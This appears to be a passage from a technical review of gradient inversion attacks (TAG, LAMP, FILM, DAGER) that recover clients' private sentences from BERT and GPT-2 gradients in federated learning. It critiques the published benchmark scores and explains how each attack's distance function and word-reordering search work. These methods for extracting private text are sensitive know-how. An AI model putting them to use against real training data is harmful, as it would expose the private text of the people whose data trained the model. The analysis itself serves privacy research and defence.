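Balunović and colleagues tested this by training a small network on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They added Gaussian or Laplacian noise to the gradient of one image at a time and attacked 100 images with each distance. All the attacks favoured smooth images in the same way. The scores are in decibels, and higher is better.

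| Images and training steps | Gaussian noise: l2 / l1 / cosine | Laplacian noise: l2 / l1 / cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0 steps | 19.95 / 19.39 / 19.70 | 18.86 / 19.99 / 18.64 |
| Digits, 500 steps | 16.18 / 15.86 / 15.39 | 15.47 / 16.31 / 15.14 |
| Photographs, 0 steps | 21.81 / 21.49 / 21.53 | 21.02 / 21.89 / 20.87 |
| Photographs, 500 steps | 18.64 / 18.00 / 18.34 | 18.37 / 19.11 / 18.02 |

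The distance that fits the noise performed best in all eight comparisons. Under Gaussian noise, l2 was better than the next best distance by only about 0.3 decibels. Under Laplacian noise, l1 was better by 0.7 to 1.1 decibels, or roughly 16 to 23% less squared error than the next best distance.

The smaller leads are hard to trust. Balunović and colleagues also ran an attack that minimises the exact Bayesian formula. Under Gaussian noise, this is the same as the l2 attack up to a constant factor, but their scores differed by up to 0.7 decibels. Part of that difference may come from an optional weighting of layers, which they allowed only for the l2, l1 and cosine attacks, and part from the search. Such details can therefore produce a lead of 0.3 decibels.

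A more controlled test supports the same conclusion. It used synthetic 20-dimensional inputs drawn from a known Gaussian distribution, so p(x) was exact, and added Laplacian noise to the gradients of a two-layer network. The attack that assumed Gaussian inputs and Laplacian noise ended significantly closer to the true input than the other three attacks.

Balunović and colleagues list the assumptions behind several earlier attacks, but not those behind TAG. The rest of this paragraph is an inference from their method. With the l2 term squared, TAG's distance corresponds to noise whose density in each entry is proportional to exp(−c(rᵢ² + α|rᵢ|)) for some constant c. This density has a sharp peak at zero, like Laplacian noise, but large values are as rare as under Gaussian noise. A client that added Gaussian and Laplacian noise together would get a different density. If the l2 term is not squared,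 the density does not factor into a separate term for each entry.

No common defence adds noise of either kind. DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, for which, in theory, squared l2 alone is the right choice. Deng and colleagues also attacked gradients with no added noise, so if the extra term helps on text, noise is probably not the reason.

### Cosine distance

Geiping and colleagues proposed a different replacement for l2. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two gradients:

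1 − (g · g′) / (‖g‖₂ ‖g′‖₂)

The cosine distance is 0 if the gradients point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Geiping and colleagues argue that the length of a gradient reflects only how well the model already handles the example. The direction shows how a training step on one example would change the model's predictions on another, so it carries more information about the data.

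For a classifier with two classes, we can see the two parts separately. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct class, z the score of that class and z̄ the score of the other one. The gradient for one sentence is

g = −(1 − p) ∂(z − z̄)/∂W

The factor 1 − p measures how wrong the model is, and it affects only the length of the gradient. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, the factor is 0.5. If training raises the probability to 0.99, the factor is 0.01, fifty times smaller.

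When the true gradient is short, l2 and l1 distances can mislead, because any dummy gradient near zero is close to it. Suppose the true gradient is (0.03, 0.04). One dummy input gives (0.09, 0.12), which has the right direction but is three times too long. Another gives (0.004, −0.003), which is almost zero and at right angles to the true gradient. The l2 distances are 0.10 and 0.05, and the l1 distances are 0.14 and 0.07, so the second input is closer by both measures. Cosine distance, which compares only direction, is 0 for the first input and 1 for the second. On a well-trained model, an l2 search can therefore reduce its distance by finding any input that the model classifies correctly with high confidence, since that input's gradient is also near zero.

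Because cosine distance ignores gradient length, it can't distinguish some inputs that an exact match would rule out. In the one-layer model without a bias, with weights 0.5 and 0.25 and a target of 0.25, only (2, −1) and its twin (−4/3, 2/3) matched the gradient exactly. Cosine distance is also zero at (4, −2), (6, −3) and other multiples, because their gradients point the same way. Adding the bias gradient removes this ambiguity. For text, the ambiguity should do little harm if the attacker decodes by angle.

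Large entries dominate cosine distance just as they dominate squared l2 distance, because if we rescale both gradients to length one, the squared l2 distance between them is exactly twice the cosine distance. In LAMP, Balunović and colleagues even out the layers by computing the cosine for each layer and averaging the results, so a layer with a tiny gradient counts as much as one with a huge gradient. Geiping and colleagues compute a single cosine over the whole gradient.

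### The three distances on text

Deng and colleagues compared TAG as a whole with DLG. Their ablations varied the model's weights, the sentence length and the vocabulary but did not remove the l1 term on its own. The best test of the term comes from LAMP, where Balunović and colleagues changed the distance and kept the rest of the attack, including its language-model search for natural word order. They used noise-free gradients from a pretrained BERT to try to recover single sentences from CoLA and from two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and the longer Rotten Tomatoes. Each cell gives ROUGE-1 followed by ROUGE-2.

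| Private text | l2 | l2 plus l1 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 69.4 / 30.1 | 87.5 / 47.5 | 89.6 / 51.9 |
| SST-2 | 72.4 / 44.1 | 88.6 / 57.4 | 88.8 / 56.9 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 31.9 / 5.5 | 51.4 / 10.2 | 64.7 / 16.3 |

Adding l1 raised ROUGE-1 by 16 to 20 points on all three collections, far more than chance would explain. When Balunović and colleagues repeated the CoLA test on ten other sets of 100 sentences, the ROUGE-1 of the l2 plus l1 version had a standard deviation of 3.7 points across sets.

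Unequal tuning is a more serious concern. Balunović and colleagues tuned the cosine version and the l2 plus l1 version separately, first trying 50 combinations of settings on 10 CoLA sentences and then the best 10 combinations on 20 more. They list no settings for l2 alone and do not mention tuning it. LAMP adds the distance to two other terms, a penalty on the length of the dummy vectors and a language model score, and the best weights for these terms depend on the size of the distance. The tuned weights were 1 and 0.2 for cosine, and 25 and 60 for l2 plus l1.

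If the l2 version kept the weights of 25 and 60, both extra terms may have been much too strong, because removing the l1 term makes the distance 8.7 times smaller for an evenly spread residual in the attention matrix. If it used the smaller cosine weights, the terms may have been too weak, but that seems to explain the result less well, because dropping either term from the cosine version lowered ROUGE-1 on CoLA by no more than about five points. In the Bayesian study on images, the same group had found that an attack's success was very sensitive to its settings, so they had tuned every distance separately.

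The comparison of DLG and TAG has the same weakness, since DLG reused TAG's settings with alpha set to zero. The one exception was BERT-large. Balunović and colleagues tuned each method's learning rate for that model, and the two had almost the same ROUGE-1 on CoLA, 82.7 and 82.9. The l1 term probably helps, but tuning the l2 attack separately might close part of the gap.

The cosine results also cast doubt on Deng and colleagues' explanation that l2 does worse because large gradient entries outweigh small ones. Cosine distance lets large entries within a layer dominate just as l2 does, yet on single sentences it did about as well as l2 plus l1 or better, so this cannot be the only reason. Much of the search with l2 may also go into matching the length of the gradient, but the experiments do not separate these explanations.

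On single sentences, cosine usually does modestly better than l2 plus l1. Over the ten extra sets of CoLA sentences, cosine averaged 87.8 on ROUGE-1 and 48.4 on ROUGE-2, compared with 83.1 and 40.7 for l2 plus l1. One exception is BERT-large on Rotten Tomatoes, where l2 plus l1 scored 77.6 on ROUGE-1 and cosine scored 73.4.

Cosine's lead becomes very large once the client has fine-tuned the model. After two epochs (passes through the training data) on CoLA, cosine still scored 85.8 and 46.2, while l2 plus l1 fell to 40.3 and 9.3. The same happened on both film-review datasets. We would expect this from the factor 1 − p, and Balunović and colleagues likewise note that cosine works well for small gradients because it ignores their length. An attacker who used only l2 plus l1 could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning protects the text.

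On batches the order reverses, as Dimitar Dimitrov, one of LAMP's developers, points out in a 2022 blog post about the attack. These are the scores for CoLA on the pretrained model:

| Sentences per batch | l2 plus l1 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5 / 47.5 | 89.6 / 51.9 |
| 2 | 78.0 / 31.4 | 74.4 / 29.5 |
| 4 | 66.2 / 21.8 | 55.2 / 14.5 |

On Rotten Tomatoes, cosine went from 13 points ahead on ROUGE-1 for single reviews to 9 points behind for pairs.

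Balunović and colleagues do not explain the reversal. It may be partly because a batch gradient averages the gradients of several sentences, each with its own factor 1 − p. A sentence that the model gets badly wrong contributes more than one it gets right, which changes the direction of the average as well as its length. Cosine distance then cannot remove the effect of how well the model handles each sentence. This would explain why cosine distance loses its advantage, but not why it does worse. Lost information is probably not the reason, since cosine distance discards only one number per layer. The settings may also contribute, because Balunović and colleagues report one set for each distance on this model and do not mention retuning for batches.

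## What TAG recovered, and what a re-run found

TAG, which lacks LAMP's language model, finds many of a sentence's words but few of its adjacent word pairs. Deng and colleagues measured this in 2021 on models of several sizes. A year later, Balunović and colleagues re-ran DLG and TAG with their own code. They confirmed that TAG usually recovers more than DLG but rejected the claim that small models leak less.

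### The 2021 experiments

Deng and colleagues attacked single sentences from three datasets in GLUE, a standard collection of English tasks for language models. Two of them, CoLA and SST-2, contain mostly short sentences. The third, RTE, has longer texts from news and Wikipedia, and its task is to decide whether one text follows from another.

The models were BERT-base, BERT-large, two sizes of TinyBERT and a basic two-layer Transformer. TinyBERT is a compressed BERT, a small network that learned to imitate the full one. Each attack ran for up to 1,000 iterations. These are the averages over the three datasets for all models except the basic Transformer:

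| Model | Layers | Embedding size | Recover Rate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Minutes per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT-4 | 4 | 312 | 29.45 | 27.07 | 3.12 | 22.41 | 8 |
| TinyBERT-6 | 6 | 768 | 38.37 | 34.95 | 6.54 | 30.87 | 9 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 40.84 | 41.95 | 7.77 | 38.08 | 21 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 49.62 | 48.67 | 15.03 | 53.09 | 28 |

In its best case, TAG recovered eight tokens of a nine-token CoLA sentence, or 88.89%, which Deng and colleagues round to "up to 90%" in their abstract. The averages are much lower, and lower still for word pairs (ROUGE-2). A nine-token sentence has eight adjacent pairs, so a ROUGE-2 of 15% on BERT-large means about one correct pair per sentence of that length. On TinyBERT-4, it is about one correct pair in every four such sentences.

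Deng and colleagues write that BERT-large leaked 30% more than TinyBERT-4, 20% more than TinyBERT-6 and 10% more than BERT-base. But by the Recover Rates they report, the differences are 68%, 29% and 21% in relative terms, or 20, 11 and 9 percentage points.

The TAG paper also tracked how close the dummy embeddings came to the true ones on TinyBERT-4. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, rose from 0.42 after five iterations to 0.93 after 200. But the 0.93 is weaker evidence of a match than it sounds, because the paper first reduced the embeddings from 312 numbers to the few that vary most, and plotted two. Two random directions in a plane have a cosine similarity of 0.93 or more about 12% of the time, while in 312 dimensions this practically never happens.

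The TAG paper compares TAG with DLG by attacking BERT with both methods on 100 random sentences from CoLA and RTE. TAG's scores were about 1.5 times DLG's on Recover Rate, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, and about 2.7 times DLG's on ROUGE-2 (2.5 times, according to the abstract). The paper reports only these ratios, so we can't tell how many words or word pairs either attack recovered.

The TAG paper prints the output of both attacks for two sentences about a conference, which were found online and attacked on the basic Transformer. It reports that TAG recovered more than twice as many words as DLG, but this is true of only one of the sentences. In that sentence, about reviewers, TAG found 11 of the 16 words and DLG found 5. In the other, about plans during the pandemic, TAG found 14 of 20 words and DLG found 13. Each attack also got nine adjacent pairs right in the pandemic sentence, and DLG recovered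 its last eight words in the correct order. The word counts ignore capitals and count a repeated word only as often as it occurs in the original.

### Starting weights, pretraining, length and vocabulary

Deng and colleagues then varied the conditions on TinyBERT-6. They tested the starting weights on one sample sentence from CoLA. The rows below are in order of the standard deviation of the weights, which for a uniform distribution is the range limit divided by √3.

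| Starting weights | Standard deviation | Recover Rate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, ±0.01 | 0.006 | 36.21 | 39.39 | 44.39 |
| Normal | 0.010 | 50.12 | 54.54 | 66.66 |
| Uniform, ±0.02 | 0.012 | 52.17 | 44.27 | 46.98 |
| Uniform, ±0.03 | 0.017 | 60.25 | 60.98 | 57.43 |
| Normal | 0.020 | 41.57 | 45.56 | 40.01 |
| Normal | 0.030 | 33.33 | 35.71 | 37.01 |

Deng and colleagues observe that a wider spread helped the attack when the weights were drawn from a uniform distribution and hurt it when they were drawn from a normal one. But when the results are ordered by standard deviation, both trends fit a single curve, which rises to a Recover Rate of 60% at a standard deviation of 0.017 and then falls. The size of the weights may therefore matter more than the shape of their distribution. Neither interpretation is secure, because the results come from only one sentence.

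Deng and colleagues also don't say whether these numbers come from single runs or averages. They are presumably averages, because a sentence would need at least about 400 tokens for exactly 50.12% of them to be recovered in one run. The abstract adds that TAG works well on more weight distributions than DLG, but the paper gives no DLG scores for this test.

The tests of pretraining, length and vocabulary share one baseline, TinyBERT-6 with random weights on CoLA sentences of up to ten words. Deng and colleagues do not say how many sentences they used.

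| Condition | Recover Rate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34.13 | 30.84 | 6.41 |
| Pretrained weights | 48.76 | 45.68 | 8.01 |
| RTE texts of more than 50 words | 22.70 | 13.40 | 1.09 |
| Vocabulary of 21,128 tokens instead of 30,522 | 54.61 | 54.87 | 11.83 |

Pretraining helped the attack on CoLA. On SST-2, it raised the Recover Rate from 33.82% to 43.85% but lowered ROUGE-2 from 5.45 to 4.26. Deng and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may contain more information than a freshly initialised one.

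The attack recovered a smaller share of the longer RTE texts than of the CoLA sentences, but more tokens per text. A Recover Rate of 23% on a 50-token text is about 11 tokens, while 34% of a ten-token sentence is three or four. RTE and CoLA also differ in subject and style, so length may not explain the whole gap.

The vocabulary test is the hardest to interpret because the smaller vocabulary comes from a Chinese version of BERT, while the CoLA sentences are in English. A Chinese vocabulary contains fewer whole English words, so the tokenizer probably split many words into short, common pieces or replaced them with a marker for unknown words. Such tokens would be easier for an attacker to guess, so the higher scores may have little to do with the vocabulary's size.

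### Problems with the scores

Recover Rate uses the best iteration of a run. Finding that iteration and deciding when to stop the run both require the true tokens, which an attacker doesn't have. An attacker would instead stop after a fixed number of iterations, or when the distance between the gradients stops falling, and take the text from that point.

That text isn't always the best one of the run. Balunović and colleagues show TAG's progress on the sentence "i have six too many marbles". After 2,000 steps, the recovered text had every word except "marbles". After 2,500, only three of the six words were correct, because "i" had disappeared and "many" had become "manys". Counted in tokens, however, the two texts seem equally good. BERT appears to split "marbles" into "marble" and "s", so the stray "s" after "many" is one of the true tokens.

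Choosing the best iteration seems to make little difference to the 2021 averages. Recover Rate is one to three points above ROUGE-1 for three of the models. For BERT-base it is one point below, which shouldn't happen if both scores count the same tokens, since the best iteration can't be worse than the last. The gap is larger on the long RTE texts, at 22.70 against 13.40.

The ROUGE-L scores have a clearer fault. Every word that counts towards ROUGE-L also counts towards ROUGE-1, so ROUGE-L can't be the higher of the two. Lin states this property in *ROUGE*. Yet Deng and colleagues report a ROUGE-L of 53.09 and a ROUGE-1 of 48.67 for BERT-large. ROUGE-L is also higher in four of the six rows for starting weights.

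The row for normal weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 suggests a possible cause. Its ROUGE-1 of 54.54 is six elevenths and its ROUGE-2 of 30 is three tenths, which fits a text of eleven tokens, with ten adjacent pairs. Its ROUGE-L of 66.66 is six ninths, which fits nine tokens but not eleven. BERT adds a special marker at each end of a sentence, so Deng and colleagues may have counted the two markers in ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 but not in ROUGE-L. This is a guess, and the other rows do not reduce to such simple fractions.

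Whatever the cause, the ROUGE-L scores in the 2021 results are not comparable with the ROUGE-1 scores there or with ROUGE-L scores in later work. The claim that BERT-large leaks 1.5 times as much as BERT-base by ROUGE-L depends on the faulty value.

### The re-run of DLG and TAG

Balunović and colleagues attacked 100 random sentences from each of CoLA, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes. They used Rotten Tomatoes instead of RTE as the dataset with longer texts. They ran DLG and TAG for 2,500 steps, or 10,000 on BERT-large. The attacker knew each sentence's label in advance, unlike in the 2021 experiments.

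Balunović and colleagues write that they assume the client does not train the embeddings, but Feng and colleagues list the Balunović experiments among those with trainable embeddings. If Feng and colleagues are right, the attacker could have read the words directly from the embedding gradient.

Each cell gives ROUGE-1 followed by ROUGE-2.

| Model | CoLA: DLG | CoLA: TAG | SST-2: DLG | SST-2: TAG | Rotten Tomatoes: DLG | Rotten Tomatoes: TAG |
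|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT-6 | 37.7 / 3.0 | 43.9 / 3.8 | 42.0 / 5.4 | 43.5 / 9.4 | 20.4 / 1.1 | 25.8 / 1.5 |
| BERT-base | 59.3 / 7.7 | 78.9 / 10.2 | 65.4 / 17.7 | 75.6 / 18.9 | 38.6 / 1.4 | 60.3 / 3.5 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 36.2 / 2.0 | 40.2 / 3.1 | 36.0 / 2.7 | 40.0 / 5.7 | 20.1 / 0.4 | 26.7 / 0.9 |
| BERT-large | 82.7 / 10.5 | 82.9 / 14.6 | 78.4 / 18.1 | 80.8 / 16.8 | 66.8 / 3.1 | 73.6 / 4.4 |

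The pretrained TinyBERT-6 allows the most direct comparison with the 2021 results. On CoLA, Deng and colleagues reported a ROUGE-1 of 45.7 and a ROUGE-2 of 8.0, and the re-run scored lower, at 43.9 and 3.8. On SST-2, the re-run scored higher, at 43.5 and 9.4 compared with 36.4 and 4.3. The two sets of results agree fairly well, given the differences in sentences and settings.

On BERT-base, the re-run scored much higher than the original 2021 experiments, which averaged a ROUGE-1 of 42 over CoLA, SST-2 and RTE. If the three datasets counted equally, the 2021 average for CoLA and SST-2 alone was at most 63, and only if TAG recovered nothing from RTE. The re-run averaged 77 on those two. The extra steps, the known labels and a tuned learning rate may all have contributed to the higher score.

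TAG recovers about four-fifths of the words in a short sentence from BERT-base's gradients, but only about one in ten adjacent word pairs on CoLA. Balunović and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the CoLA test on ten other sets of 100 sentences. TAG averaged 74.4 on ROUGE-1 and 10.7 on ROUGE-2, with standard deviations across sets of 3.1 and 1.8. DLG averaged 56.2 and 6.5, with standard deviations of 5.0 and 1.6.

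*DAGER* (2024) later reported a ROUGE-1 of 78.9 ± 4.4 and a ROUGE-2 of 10.3 for TAG on CoLA with BERT-base. All the scores for single sentences on BERT-base are within 0.3 points of the 2022 ones. This suggests that the scores come from the same code and sentences, so they are little evidence of whether an independent team would get the same result.

The same comparison also tested GPT-2, on which TAG almost completely failed. Its ROUGE-1 on single CoLA sentences was 7.0, compared with 73.3 for LAMP. Both attacks used the settings from their original studies, which were chosen for BERT-type models. LAMP recovered most of the words, also by gradient matching, so GPT-2's gradient clearly contains them. TAG might do better with settings tuned for GPT-2, but its scores on BERT do not automatically carry over to other models.

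Fine-tuning also made TAG much weaker. After two epochs, its ROUGE-1 fell from 78.9 to 40.2 on CoLA, and by about half on the film reviews. This complicates Deng and colleagues' explanation for the effect of pretraining, that gradients reveal more when the model has learned more, because further training should then have helped the attack. LAMP with cosine distance recovered most of the words, so they were still in the gradient.

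The size of the drop may depend on which sentences the client trains on. A sentence the model was already fine-tuned on tends to produce a smaller gradient than a new one, and TAG's distance works poorly on small gradients. Balunović and colleagues say in their main text that they took the sentences from the training sets, but in their appendix that they took them from the test sets. The training sets would be the more realistic choice, because clients in federated learning commonly train on the same examples several times.

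### How much the l1 term added

Balunović and colleagues ran DLG by setting alpha to zero in TAG, which removes the l1 term, so their comparison also tests the effect of that term. TAG had the higher ROUGE-1 score in all twelve comparisons. It gained 10 to 22 points on BERT-base but only 1.5 to 6.6 points on TinyBERT-6 and the fine-tuned model.

Balunović and colleagues write that DLG was consistently worse than TAG on every measure, but DLG scored slightly higher in two cases, both on BERT-large. Its ROUGE-2 on SST-2 was 18.1 to TAG's 16.8, and its ROUGE-L on CoLA was 55.8 to TAG's 55.5.

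The ratios from 2021 reappear only on the longer texts. For BERT-base on Rotten Tomatoes, TAG's ROUGE-1 was 1.6 times DLG's and its ROUGE-2 was 2.5 times DLG's. On CoLA both ratios were 1.3, and on SST-2 they were 1.2 and 1.1. Deng and colleagues had mixed CoLA with the long texts of RTE, which may explain their larger ratios. Even on Rotten Tomatoes, both attacks recovered very few adjacent pairs of tokens. A review of 20 tokens has 19 such pairs, and DLG recovered about one pair for every four reviews of that length, while TAG recovered about two pairs for every three.

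Balunović and colleagues tuned the two attacks separately only on BERT-large. They tried five learning rates between 0.01 and 0.1 on ten CoLA sentences, and chose 0.1 for DLG and 0.01 for TAG. The gap in ROUGE-1 between the two attacks almost disappeared on CoLA but was 2.4 points on SST-2 and 6.8 on Rotten Tomatoes.

This could mean separate tuning removes most of the benefit of the l1 term, at least on the dataset used for tuning. But the BERT-large runs also had a different optimiser, a limit on the size of each update and four times as many steps. The chosen rates are at opposite ends of the range, so either attack might have done better with a rate outside it. A fairer test would tune DLG separately on BERT-base, where the l1 term appears to help most.

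### Whether smaller models leak less

Deng and colleagues concluded that smaller language models tend to resist gradient attacks better, and proposed considering data security alongside accuracy, speed and memory when choosing a model's size. Their averages support the conclusion, since every score in the table rises with model size.

The re-run found the same order for TAG but not for LAMP. The scores are ROUGE-1.

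| Private text | Attack | TinyBERT-6 | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | TAG | 43.9 | 78.9 | 82.9 |
| CoLA | LAMP, cosine | 93.9 | 89.6 | 92.0 |
| SST-2 | TAG | 43.5 | 75.6 | 80.8 |
| SST-2 | LAMP, cosine | 91.6 | 88.8 | 88.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | TAG | 25.8 | 60.3 | 73.6 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | LAMP, cosine | 76.0 | 64.7 | 73.4 |

LAMP recovered more words from TinyBERT-6 than from BERT-base on all three datasets, and also more than from BERT-large. Balunović and colleagues conclude that smaller models can't solve the privacy problem. This is convincing for TinyBERT-6, because TAG's low scores might have meant that the gradient didn't contain the words, but LAMP's high scores show that it did.

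The reason TAG does so badly on TinyBERT-6 is less certain. It isn't TAG's distance, because LAMP with the same l2 plus l1 distance scored 94.5 on CoLA. LAMP's language model and its penalty on vector length don't seem to be the main reason either. On BERT-base with cosine distance, removing one or the other lowered ROUGE-1 by three to five points, whereas the two attacks are 50 points apart on TinyBERT-6.

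The learning rate is a more likely cause, because a rate that suits the 12-layer BERT-base may be too high for a six-layer model. In the re-run, TAG kept the rate of 0.1 that Balunović and colleagues had tuned on BERT-base, while LAMP started at 0.01 and lowered it during the run. Deng and colleagues also used a fairly high rate, 0.05, and got a similar score on this model.

LAMP's re-run leaves out TinyBERT-4, the smallest and lowest-scoring model in the 2021 averages. TinyBERT-6 has half as many layers as BERT-base but the same embedding size, whereas TinyBERT-4's embeddings are less than half as wide. The re-run therefore doesn't show whether TinyBERT-4 leaks less.

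Embedding width does limit *DAGER*, an attack that does not use gradient matching. With 16 film reviews per batch, it recovered nearly all the text from both GPT-2 and the wider GPT-2-large. With 64 reviews, its ROUGE-1 was 2.8 on GPT-2 and 44.1 on GPT-2-large. The attack is no longer exact once a batch has more tokens than an embedding has numbers, so a wider model can leak more text at once. This limit would do little to protect the single sentences in TAG's tests, since even TinyBERT-4 has 312 numbers per embedding and a CoLA sentence usually has fewer than ten words.

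## Why the words come back in the wrong order

In the re-run, TAG recovered about four-fifths of the words in short sentences but few of the adjacent word pairs. Balunović and colleagues give an example from CoLA in which the private sentence was "mary has never kissed a man who is taller than john" and TAG returned "man seem taller than mary ,. kissed has john mph never". TAG recovered eight of the eleven words, but "taller than" is the only correct pair. In a film review that praised a "lovely depiction of the mysteries of friendship", it recovered 11 of the 12 words and again got only one pair right, "depiction of".

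Even a complete word list would not determine the sentence's meaning, because the same eleven words also make "john has never kissed a man who is taller than mary".

### How word order enters the gradient

Attention depends only on the vectors it receives, so if we shuffle the vectors that enter a BERT layer, the outputs come out shuffled in the same way and otherwise unchanged. The gradient of a weight matrix W in that layer is a sum over positions:

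∂L/∂W = Σᵢ zᵢ δᵢᵀ

Here zᵢ is the vector that W multiplies at position i, and δᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the product Wzᵢ. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. BERT's classifier reads only the output for a marker at the start of the sentence, so without position embeddings, all 39,916,800 orders of eleven different words after the marker would give the same gradient. In GPT-2, order would affect the gradient even without position embeddings, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

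Position embeddings break the tie in BERT, but a continuous search can get around them. Let pᵢ be the position embedding for position i, and suppose the true tokens at positions 1 and 2 have embeddings a and b, so that the first layer receives a + p₁ and b + p₂. The search can put its dummy vectors anywhere, including these two places:

- position 1: b + (p₂ − p₁)
- position 2: a + (p₁ − p₂)

Once the model adds p₁ and p₂, the first layer receives the same two vectors as before, in swapped positions. The gradients of all attention and feed-forward matrices therefore match exactly. Only the gradient of the position table differs, and a client that freezes the table does not send that gradient. If p₂ − p₁ is small compared with the gaps between token embeddings, the attacker decodes the right words in the wrong order, with b before a.

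This fits Feng and colleagues' explanation that the order is lost because token embeddings dominate position embeddings. The published experiments do not show how often a search ends at exactly such a point.

Small steps are also a poor way to correct a wrong order. To exchange "mary" and "john" gradually, the search has to move each vector to the other word's embedding. Halfway along a straight path, neither vector matches either name, so the gradient distance usually rises before it can fall, and gradient descent does not follow a path that increases it.

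### LAMP's search

LAMP alternates the continuous search with moves that rearrange whole tokens. It draws 500 random starting points, keeps the one with the smallest matching distance, tries 500 shuffles of it and again keeps the best. Then each round consists of 75 gradient steps followed by 200 random candidates, each one move away from the current text. There are four kinds of move, shown here with cases where a single move restores "my sister starts treatment on monday":

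| Move | Text before the move | What LAMP does |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | monday sister starts treatment on my | exchanges "monday" and "my" |
| Move token | starts my sister treatment on monday | puts "starts" after "sister" |
| Move subsequence | my sister on monday starts treatment | puts "on monday" after "treatment" |
| Move prefix | treatment on monday my sister starts | puts the first three words at the end |

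LAMP keeps the best candidate of each round if it scores lower than the current text. The score is the sum of the matching distance, a penalty on the length of the dummy vectors, and the weighted perplexity of the decoded text under GPT-2. A run on BERT-base stops after 2,000 gradient steps, or about 27 rounds, with at most one move per round.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a language model finds a text. Balunović and colleagues use the average negative log-probability per token:

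−(1/n) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Perplexity is usually defined as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If GPT-2 gives every token of a text a probability of 1 in 10, the average is 2.3 and the perplexity is 10. If each probability is 1 in 1,000, the average is 6.9 and the perplexity is 1,000. The paper's example is "nice weather is". Changing it to "weather is nice" should hardly change the matching distance, but it makes the text far more probable.

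The language model strongly influences this choice. With cosine distance, the tuned weight on perplexity was 0.2. An order that lowers the average from 6.9 to 2.3 therefore gains 0.92 points, almost enough to offset the gradient going from perfectly aligned to perpendicular. But the gradient steps in the next round don't use perplexity, and can pull the text back towards the observed gradient.

The length penalty may also affect word order. It keeps the dummy vectors about as long on average as the vocabulary's embeddings. Position embeddings have a fixed length, so as the dummy vectors grow, position makes up a smaller share of the sum that enters the first layer.

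### How much the language model adds

On CoLA, ROUGE-2 rose from 10.2 with TAG to 51.9 with LAMP's cosine version. ROUGE-1 rose much less, from 78.9 to 89.6, so most of the improvement was in word order. Balunović and colleagues then removed parts of the attack one at a time. Each cell gives ROUGE-1 followed by ROUGE-2 for single sentences on BERT-base.

| Version | CoLA | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes |
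|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP, cosine | 89.6 / 51.9 | 88.8 / 56.9 | 64.7 / 16.3 |
| No length penalty | 84.5 / 38.0 | 83.3 / 44.7 | 57.8 / 11.1 |
| All moves at the end | 87.4 / 28.6 | 85.4 / 42.4 | 65.0 / 11.4 |
| No moves | 86.6 / 29.6 | 84.1 / 40.0 | 61.5 / 10.2 |
| Moves, but no language model | 86.7 / 26.6 | 82.6 / 37.0 | 64.0 / 9.9 |
| TAG | 78.9 / 10.2 | 75.6 / 18.9 | 60.3 / 3.5 |

Even without any moves, LAMP has a ROUGE-2 score nearly three times TAG's on CoLA. About half of the improvement over TAG on all three collections therefore comes from other changes, such as the cosine distance, the length penalty, the choice of starting point and the learning rate, and the rest comes from the moves and the language model together.

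When the attack chose moves by the matching distance and length alone, without the language model, it scored slightly lower than with no moves. On CoLA the difference is 3 points, which may be chance, since ten runs of the full attack from different random starts had a standard deviation of 2.4. Making all the moves after the gradient steps was hardly better than making none.

A plausible explanation for both failures is that the search adjusts each dummy vector to fit its position. LAMP moves the dummy vectors themselves, not the embeddings of the decoded words, so a vector adjusted to fit position 5 keeps that adjustment when LAMP moves it to position 2. Even a correct move can therefore increase the matching distance at first. Removing the adjustment takes further gradient steps, and there are none after a move at the end of the run.

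### FILM: a word list and a beam search

Gupta and colleagues' attack, FILM, does not use gradient matching. It targets GPT-2 while a client trains the model to predict the next word, and it works in three stages.

1. Read the words of the batch from the non-zero rows of the embedding gradient.
2. Build a sentence from left to right by beam search. FILM begins with the words that have a capital letter, extends each partial sentence with words from the list, and keeps the most probable ones at every step, up to 40 words. The word list gives no counts, so a penalty on repeated word pairs discourages loops.
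3. Rearrange phrases for 200 steps, then swap, delete or insert single tokens for another 200.

FILM's second stage uses the model under attack as its language model. That model may have trained on the private sentences in earlier rounds, and FILM benefits from what it has memorised. For single sentences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, average ROUGE-L was 41 before the model had trained on any client data and 53 afterwards.

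FILM's third stage scores a candidate by its perplexity plus the length of its gradient. Gupta and colleagues chose this score because training sentences tend to have lower perplexity and shorter gradients than slightly altered copies, which they illustrate with five sentences. But the score doesn't compare the candidate's gradient with the one the client sent, and no other step after the first stage checks the text against that gradient.

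These are FILM's average results on WikiText-103 and on emails from the energy company Enron, with the best of 20 batches in brackets:

| Sentences per batch | WikiText-103: ROUGE-1 | WikiText-103: ROUGE-2 | Enron: ROUGE-1 | Enron: ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 (100) | 44 (100) | 73 (100) | 45 (100) |
| 16 | 38 (61) | 16 (44) | 41 (81) | 20 (74) |
| 128 | 37 (50) | 14 (24) | 37 (72) | 19 (68) |

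Gupta and colleagues call recovery at a batch size of one near-perfect, which is true of the best cases but not the averages. With larger batches, each score is for one recovered sentence, not the whole batch. FILM still did much better than TAG, which averaged 39 and 15 on single WikiText sentences.

### Plausible text that was never there

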